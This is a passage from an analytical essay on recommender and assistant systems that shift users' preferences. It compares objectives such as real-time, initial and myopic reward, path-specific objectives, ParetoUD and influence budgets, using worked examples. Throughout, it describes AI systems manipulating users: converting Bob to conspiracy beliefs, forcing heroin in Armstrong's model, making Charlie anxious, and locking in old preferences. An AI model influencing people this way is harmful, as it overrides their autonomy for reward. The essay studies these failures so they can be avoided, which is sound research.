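We can look for the missing facts by swapping them between the cases. Suppose Diana's employer put the trainer on her phone without telling her. It shames her with pictures of fitter colleagues and has no off switch. Suppose Bob is a novelist who asked the recommender to immerse him in conspiracy theories for three months so that he could write about believers. The recommender labels each item, links to rebuttals, and stops on the agreed date. Now Bob's case seems more acceptable. A technique that learned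 only from their immediate reactions could still produce the original numbers, because Bob may loathe every item he asked for.

Some of the difference remains after the exchange. The original judgement probably rests partly on the fact that exercise is good for most people and false beliefs usually aren't, but the method of influence clearly matters too.

**Prior request.** Pettit remarks that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drinks cupboard. Diana made the same kind of request if she installed the trainer on an energetic morning because she knew what her evenings were like. Natural Bob made the opposite request. But this test depends on the starting state. If Bob is already influenced when he joins, he can ask the system never to let him lapse, and honouring his request would mean converting him again after his hike. A prior request therefore counts only if we don't object to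 how the person came to make it.

One test is **openness**, meaning whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. Diana's trainer can say "I'm reminding you because you usually skip Tuesdays" and the reminder still works. A recommender that told natural Bob "we're showing you this because believers click ten times as often" would probably put him off. The test also applies to influenced Bob, since the platform could tell him that it will try to win him back if he loses interest. But openness isn't enough to make influence acceptable, since people reach for a buzzing phone even when they know why it is buzzing.

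**Reasons.** *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that the philosophical practice that goes back to Socrates is the only general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. A trainer that says "you slept better on the days you ran" gives Diana a reason she can check. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues classified conversations with Claude, they didn't count it as a distortion of someone's values if the assistant helped the person articulate values they already held, or if it corrected a factual mistake and the person's values shifted as a result. But requiring reasons suits opinions better than habits. When Diana is tired, she already knows why she should exercise, so another argument may not help her.

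People also have preferences about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites Colburn's argument that subliminal or unconscious methods are wrong because they interfere with autonomy, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. The paper adds that a weak preference about how one's preferences change shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions can score the change from one reward function to another. Diana could then rate a reminder highly and a guilt trip badly, even if both got her to the gym. The model would then include some of the missing facts, but the two Bobs might well disagree about acceptable methods too.

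**Reversibility.** Bob's and Diana's changes are both reversible in one sense, because they wear off when the system leaves the user alone. The important question is whether the system lets them wear off. If Diana mutes the trainer for a month, a good trainer stays muted. The far-sighted recommender would use Bob's first day back to convert him again. An off switch alone won't protect Bob once he has been influenced, because he won't want to press it. A rule against trying to win back users whose interest has lapsed would protect him. It would also distinguish the two recommenders, which couldn't be done from his ratings.

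These tests all concern how a change happens. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* makes this its central question and asks that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, asks the same. The far-sighted recommender arguably fails both requirements, because it converts natural Bob by a poor method and stops influenced Bob from losing interest at his own pace. Looking at the process also avoids a difficulty described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). We can defer to the better-informed view when someone changes their mind by learning something, but when their values themselves have changed, neither the earlier nor the later values need be better informed.

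A standard based on process permits some bad results, since Bob might read both sides carefully and still end up believing that the moon landings were staged. It also forbids some changes that nearly everyone would welcome, if stealth is the only way to bring them about.

### If natural Bob was influenced too

Bob's "natural" preferences are only the ones he would have if this particular system did nothing. His dislike of conspiracy theories has earlier causes. Perhaps another platform found that people like him clicked on videos mocking conspiracy theorists, and showed him hundreds of them. Diana's enthusiasm for exercise may be partly due to years of advertisements for running shoes. The problem is older than recommender systems. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958.

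If influence discredits influenced Bob's approval, it seems to discredit natural Bob's protest as well. Restoring the Bob who existed before anyone interfered may be impossible, because there may never have been such a person, and restoring him covertly would repeat the offence. If we listened only to people whose preferences had never been influenced, we would have to dismiss every objection, because everyone's preferences have been.

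The tests are more workable when applied to the next change than to someone's whole past. A thief can't excuse himself by showing that the owner had stolen the watch too. Likewise, the earlier platform's conduct doesn't entitle the present one to convert Bob by stealth. The present platform can still offer him arguments, and he may come to think that those videos were unfair.

The exception is a company that created the starting preference itself. If last year's version of the recommender converted Bob, he will already be influenced when this year's version starts, and the company can't treat that as the state he arrived in. It would have to look at records from before the update, and for someone who joined as a child, those may not go back far enough.

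## Can the objective be changed so that influence no longer pays?

A recommender converts natural Bob because its objective, real-time reward, includes the influenced Bob's later approval. Engineers could let a different version of Bob judge each step, count fewer steps, or rule out some policies. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on the same examples. They conclude that each one either rewards influence that looks wrong or is so restrictive that the system often can't do anything.

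### Eight objectives applied to Bob

In the table, R(θ, t) is the value that the user in cognitive state θ places on step t. The user's state is θ_0 at the start, θ_t at step t and θ_H at the end. Except where noted, the system maximises the expected sum over all H steps. Bob starts out natural, with at least three steps to go.

| Objective | Formula | What the system does to Bob | Main failure |
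|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) | Converts him | Changing the user can pay |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Converts him | Ignores everyone but the last self |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ_0, t) | Leaves him alone, but keeps him influenced if he starts that way | Reward lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ R(θ, t), weighted by the chance that the user would be in state θ at step t under the do-nothing policy | Leaves him alone | Can still push people into lives they dislike |
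| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), using only policies under which the user's states develop as they would under the do-nothing policy | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t) for the present step only | Leaves him alone, but shows him conspiracy theories if he is influenced | Still rewards influence that pleases at once |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ⋆, t) for one chosen state θ⋆ | Depends on which Bob the designer chooses | Someone has to choose |
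| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that every possible self likes at least as much as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is worse for natural Bob than real-time reward. It uses influenced Bob's preferences to score the whole history, including the first item, so ten conspiracy theories score 1,000 instead of 800. Converting him increases the reward even if the system has only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. If the reply has changed a rater's opinions, that change also affects the rating.

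Natural shifts reward uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, so it allows for some change over time but leaves out any disappointment the system causes. In the clickbait example, the reader would never have become disillusioned if the recommender had shown only ordinary news. The objective therefore keeps scoring misleading headlines as a still-trusting reader would, and the recommender keeps showing them.

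### Initial reward

Engineers often learn a reward function from people first and then train a system to maximise it. If each user's answers are collected before the system can influence them, this amounts to initial reward, which judges outcomes by the user's original preferences. This seems a natural way to remove the incentive to influence users, because the system gains nothing from the approval of a user whose preferences it has changed.

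Scoring by Bob's initial preferences works if he starts out natural. But if he starts out influenced, showing him a conspiracy theory at every step scores 100H, while leaving him alone scores −100H. If he then loses interest during his month-long hike, the system still scores by his initial preferences, so it converts him again. It would do this even with one step left, when a system maximising real-time reward would leave him alone.

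Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. It can also involve stopping someone from trying things. In their cooking game example, a player at first cares only about delivering finished dishes, but comes to like any task by doing it. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep the player away from the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score, because using even one would make the player more interested in working with onions.

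Updating the reward function every month may not help, because the platform will still be influencing Bob when it surveys him. He would answer differently just after the hike, so the next month's policy could depend on the survey date.

Optimizing initial reward can also drive people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Derek, the would-be poet, wants to write even if it won't make him happy. By his original standards, the best policy is to motivate him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, although he will then hate it and rate each step at −10. His later ratings don't count toward the objective, so the same policy would be best even if he rated each step at −1,000.

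Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and people do choose vocations on those terms. That seems a fair reason for the system to help him start, but a much weaker reason to keep pushing him for years after he has changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues give a less sympathetic example, which they admit is implausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under Charlie's original preferences, this outcome gets a perfect score of 0, compared with −1 if the AI leaves him alone. The anxious Charlie rates it at −5.

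An obvious fix is for the system to plan using the user's *current* preferences, and to replan at every step in case they have changed. Such a system would leave Bob alone after his hike. It would still talk Derek into becoming a poet, but would stop encouraging him once he disliked being one. If giving up poetry revived his ambition, the system would start encouraging him again.

### Myopic reward

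Exact myopia rules out influence actions, but it still permits influence that pleases people immediately, such as clickbait and flattery. A myopic assistant still encourages Derek, because the encouragement delights him when he gets it. A long-run metric or a tuning procedure can also make a system that looks myopic optimize for future outcomes.

Myopia also rules out planning that has nothing to do with changing what people want. Suppose a language tutor can offer a game that the learner rates at 4 every day, or a week of grammar drills rated at 2 that lead to conversations rated at 9. The learner already wanted to hold conversations, and the drills only make them possible. A myopic tutor would still offer the game every day, because it considers only the immediate rating.

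### Planning as if opinions stayed the same

A better objective would keep the tutor's foresight and remove only the gain from changing the user. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this. It divides the state into a robust part, which the system may use freely, and a *delicate* part. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. The paper's examples include political beliefs.

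A path-specific objective counts the effect of an action on reward along every causal path except those that run through the delicate state. For a recommender whose users' opinions are delicate, one version works like this:

1. Record the user's present opinions, or predict how they would develop under some default policy.
2. For each possible sequence of posts, predict how often a user with *those* opinions would click.
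3. Show the first post of the best sequence.
4. Observe how the user has actually changed, and repeat.

Suppose a reader clicks on 50% of football articles and 40% of chess articles, but seeing one chess article raises the chance of a click on each later one to 90%. Over five articles, an ordinary planner predicts 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 clicks from football and 0.4 + 4 × 0.9 = 4 from chess, so it starts with chess. The path-specific planner calculates clicks as if the reader's interest in chess stayed at 40%. It predicts only 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks from chess, so it shows football. Showing chess would still lead to more clicks, but its influence on the reader no longer raises the score that the planner maximises.

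If the reader takes up chess because of a friend, the planner will start showing chess. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could shove them into the river. An ordinary agent shoves them. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so it takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short way.

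That is usually what we want, but it means the agent can benefit from its own accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it occasionally shoved the person by mistake and then used the clear path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43. A recommender like this that accidentally converted Bob would keep showing him conspiracy theories.

Designers have to decide what to assume about the user's opinions. They can assume the opinions stay fixed, apply a rule for how opinions tend to drift, or simulate how they would develop under a policy the designers trust. Farquhar and colleagues consider the last option the most principled. The assumed opinions must not depend on what the system does, or the incentive to influence the user comes back.

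The predictions are also hard to check. The planner has to predict how a reader would respond to the fifth chess article if the first four hadn't changed their interest, and no experiment can produce such a reader. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step. Designers need further assumptions, which they can build into a simulator but can't confirm on a real platform.

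### Why opinions can still shift

Removing the incentive to change users' opinions doesn't stop those opinions from changing. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users become more interested in whatever topic they see. Farquhar's team treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well.

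Over 100 runs, the path-specific objectives slowed the drift in interests but did not stop it. They lost little accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics repeatedly. Context swapping led to less drift early on but more later, and did worse in the end.

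The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since most people withstand influence from many directions. But they also note that the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, might happen to be the content that radicalises them. In that case, a recommender that planned as if opinions never changed would still show the content and radicalise the user.

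Which traits designers label delicate and which they label robust also matters. Interests and loyalty are separate variables on the simulated site, but on a real one, a person may visit more often *because* their interests have narrowed. If designers label visiting habits robust, the system can still gain by changing people in any way that makes them return.

### The heroin model

Freezing a user's preferences also requires knowing what they are. Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model* describes an AI that treats human preferences as a fact it can't change and still manipulates someone.

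The AI can choose whether to force heroin on a person. Someone who has had heroin forced on them will desperately seek more, and someone who hasn't will make a moderate effort to avoid it. The AI doesn't know the person's reward function, but it assumes the person acts rationally to maximize it. Some candidate reward functions are simple, such as "dislikes heroin". Others are conditional, such as "loves heroin if the AI has forced it on them, and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise".

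At first the AI has a sensible prior belief that heroin is bad, so it doesn't force any on the person. Then it learns exactly how people behave when they are forced to take heroin and when they aren't. If people are rational, only the conditional reward function fits both behaviors. If satisfying a strong desire counts for 2 and satisfying a mild one counts for 1, forcing heroin on the person now scores higher, so the AI does it.

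Under the AI's model, the person's preferences haven't changed, because a reward function conditional on whether they have taken heroin was true of them from the start. Better predictions made the AI's behaviour worse. More data won't correct the model, because a sufficiently complicated reward function can make any behaviour look rational. The mistake is assuming that the person is rational, when the heroin has in fact overwritten what they wanted.

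A commenter on the post found a gap in the argument. The person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour fits "loves heroin if forced" equally well if we subtract 1,000 from every score on that branch. With those lower scores, the AI wouldn't force it. Armstrong replied that he had meant the AI to take desperate seeking as a sign of high reward. The commenter asked why it wouldn't equally be a sign of misery without the drug, and Armstrong conceded the point. The example therefore shows only that such an AI *might* force heroin, depending on its prior. The scores have no fixed zero point, which is also why the two Bobs' scores couldn't be compared.

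Whether freezing Bob's "initial preferences" protects him depends on how an engineer defines them. If they are natural Bob's own opinions about every situation, including one in which he has become a believer, they include the −100 he assigns to later conspiracy theories, and the system leaves him alone. If they are a prediction of what he would like in each situation, they include enjoying conspiracy theories once he has seen one, so freezing them would not protect him. Click data provides the second kind of information much more readily than the first.

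### Penalising shifts in a simulation

Opinions can shift even when a system has no incentive to shift them, so designers might measure the shift and penalise it directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

They represented a user's preferences and each item as directions. An item is more engaging the more closely its direction matches the user's. Users see a selection of items and pick one according to a *conditional logit* model, in which the probability of choosing item x is proportional to

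(share of x in the selection) × exp(β × match between x and the user's preferences).

The higher β is, the more reliably users pick what they like. Users shift towards preferences they expect the recommender to make easy to satisfy. All users' preferences start near 130 degrees, and β peaks at 80 and 270 degrees. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users to where they choose more predictably, as in Russell's argument. Carroll and colleagues designed the setup so that manipulation would be rewarded.

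They compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They then trained both again with a changed objective, which gave equal weight to three scores for the items the user picked:

- how well the items matched the user's preferences at the time (engagement);
- how well they matched the user's *initial* preferences;
- how well they matched the preferences the user would have had with a recommender that chose at random.

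These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated interactions:

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic recommender, but by the end users liked items that their initial preferences would have rated slightly negative. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less. With the penalty, reinforcement learning's engagement fell by about 30 per cent, to below the myopic recommender's, but its items suited users' initial preferences far better.

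The penalised system's high total is weak evidence that users were better off, because Carroll and colleagues judged it by the same three scores they had trained it to maximise. Its items also matched users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). So users' preferences changed even with the penalty, and the recommender kept serving their old ones. A little of this bias towards old preferences may be a reasonable safeguard, but much more would be lock-in. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences from changing.

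The random recommender is a questionable stand-in for having no recommender. The simulated users adapt to what they expect to see, so a random feed changes their preferences too. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting shifts "natural", but a platform that used this baseline would be judging its feed by how people's preferences develop when they are shown random posts.

### Estimating the shift without seeing it

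All the figures in the table rely on knowing exactly how the simulated users change. A platform wouldn't know that, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to learn it from records. They generated 10,000 interactions of ten steps each, using a mixture of recommenders, and trained a neural network on what users saw and chose. The network had to predict each choice by estimating the user's preferences and then applying the conditional logit model, which they gave it in advance.

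The learned model was good enough for training a recommender. A penalised recommender trained only on users simulated by the model scored 5.48 for engagement with the true users and 5.61 by their initial preferences. The model was less reliable for judging whether a recommender was harmful. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the true users, its estimates were 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by preferences under a random recommender, while the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. These estimates still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, but a company using them to decide whether the feed was harmful, rather than which of two feeds was worse, could have been falsely reassured.

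The method also depends on the choice model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Without one, a change in what people pick could mean that they want different things or that they have become less careful. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat wrong choice model, it did almost as well, and its errors in predicting choices gave some indication of how wrong the model was. Real users could depart from the model in ways this test didn't cover.

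### What every self would accept

These penalties apply to every departure from the baselines, including changes that people would be grateful for. In their 2024 comparison, Carroll and colleagues propose an objective, ParetoUD, that permits some influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the user could become would like it at least as much as doing nothing. In symbols, the expected value of Σ R(θ, t) must be at least as high as under the do-nothing policy for every reachable θ. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that can't be made better for any self without becoming worse for another.

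Carroll and colleagues show where the rule helps with the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore persuade Taylor to take up either career, and Carroll and colleagues leave the choice between them to an arbitrary tie-break.

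This rule is attractive because it never compares one self's scores with another's, so the selves don't need a shared scale or zero point. The rule also stops the recommender from turning people into generous raters against the wishes of both selves.

For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Every conspiracy theory leaves natural Bob worse off by 110, by his own reckoning, and no benefit to influenced Bob can make up for it. Diana's numbers are the same, so her trainer must stay silent too. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so the rule would probably lead to inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They suggest that if only doing nothing passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

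The rule is even stricter because it also counts selves who will never exist. Suppose a long enough campaign could turn Diana into someone who hates all exercise. That possible Diana can veto every reminder, even if the trainer has no plan to create her. The more ways a system could change someone, the more vetoes there are, and the less the system may do. Erring on the side of restriction is arguably right for a powerful system, but it would also prevent a good deal of help.

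Bob can veto anything he considers worse than inaction, but inaction itself needs nobody's consent. If he arrives influenced, the system leaves him alone and he reverts, although influenced Bob rates this at −100 a step and would have rated another conspiracy theory at 100.

Unanimity doesn't guarantee acceptable methods either. In the water example, every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so an AI following ParetoUD would make him anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark that result as hard to assess. A doctor who frightened a patient into drinking more would need to justify it if leaving a glass on the desk might have worked.

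### A budget for changing people

If total bans are too strict, designers could allow a limited amount of influence. Kanwal and Tran propose this in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) as one of several limits on what a system may do while it tries to serve a person's well-being. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the user's expected preferences at step t under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. Their constraint on influence has two parts:

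- the sum of Δ(t) over all steps must not exceed a budget B;
- Δ(t) must not exceed a maximum δ at any step.

They intend the first part to limit how much a system changes someone and the second to limit how fast. The formulas don't quite do that, because Δ(t) measures how far the user is from the baseline at step t, not how far they moved during that step. A system could push someone the full distance δ overnight and satisfy the second part, while a system that took five years to move them slightly further would violate it. A speed limit would have to restrict the change from one step to the next.

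The sum has a similar problem. If a system shifts a user's preferences by one unit and the change lasts for a hundred steps, it uses a hundred units of the budget. A much larger change that wears off after two steps might use only ten. Perhaps lasting changes should use more of the budget, but then B limits size multiplied by duration, so designers would have to raise it for longer relationships with users.

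Comparing *expected* preferences can miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions. Suppose readers' politics run from −2 on the left to 2 on the right, and half the readers start at −1 and half at 1. If a recommender pushes the first group to −2 and the second to 2, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender might, the average stays at zero, so a check on the whole population would find no influence. To prevent this, designers would have to apply the limit separately to people with different starting points.

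Even for one person, a small average change can mean a small chance of a large change. If natural Bob counts as 0, influenced Bob counts as 1, and δ is 0.05, the limit allows the system to convert Bob with a probability of one in twenty. Conversion raises real-time reward by 700 over ten steps, so that chance adds 35 on average. The limit therefore makes influence less likely, but the system still gains reward from it.

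Setting the budget B to zero would make the proposal close to Carroll and colleagues' constrained real-time reward, which forbids any departure from how the user would have developed anyway. A larger budget allows both more help and more harm. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the budget, the distance measure or the baseline, and they report no experiments. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for a teaching system. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when people are already heading for harm, as with addiction.

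Their other limits cover some of what this one misses. One is that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not be expected to grow. If the conspiracy theories are false, that limit would protect Bob whatever the size of the budget, provided the designers could agree on which theories are false. Another is that the person must endorse what happened, judged by the preferences they end up with. Bob's conversion would easily pass that test, for the same reason that final reward favours it.

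A limit for each person also doesn't limit the combined effect on a society. If a platform shifted the opinions of 50 million readers slightly in the same direction, it could change the result of an election while keeping every reader within the limit. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies how strongly aligned systems interact with changing conditions, social networks and differences between people. It argues that current methods assume stability, either by aiming at a fixed set of values or by personalising to whatever preferences the system currently infers. Either approach could cause lock-in on a larger scale. If Bob alone is stuck with last year's opinions, his friends might talk him out of them, but if they use the same assistant, they may be stuck too.
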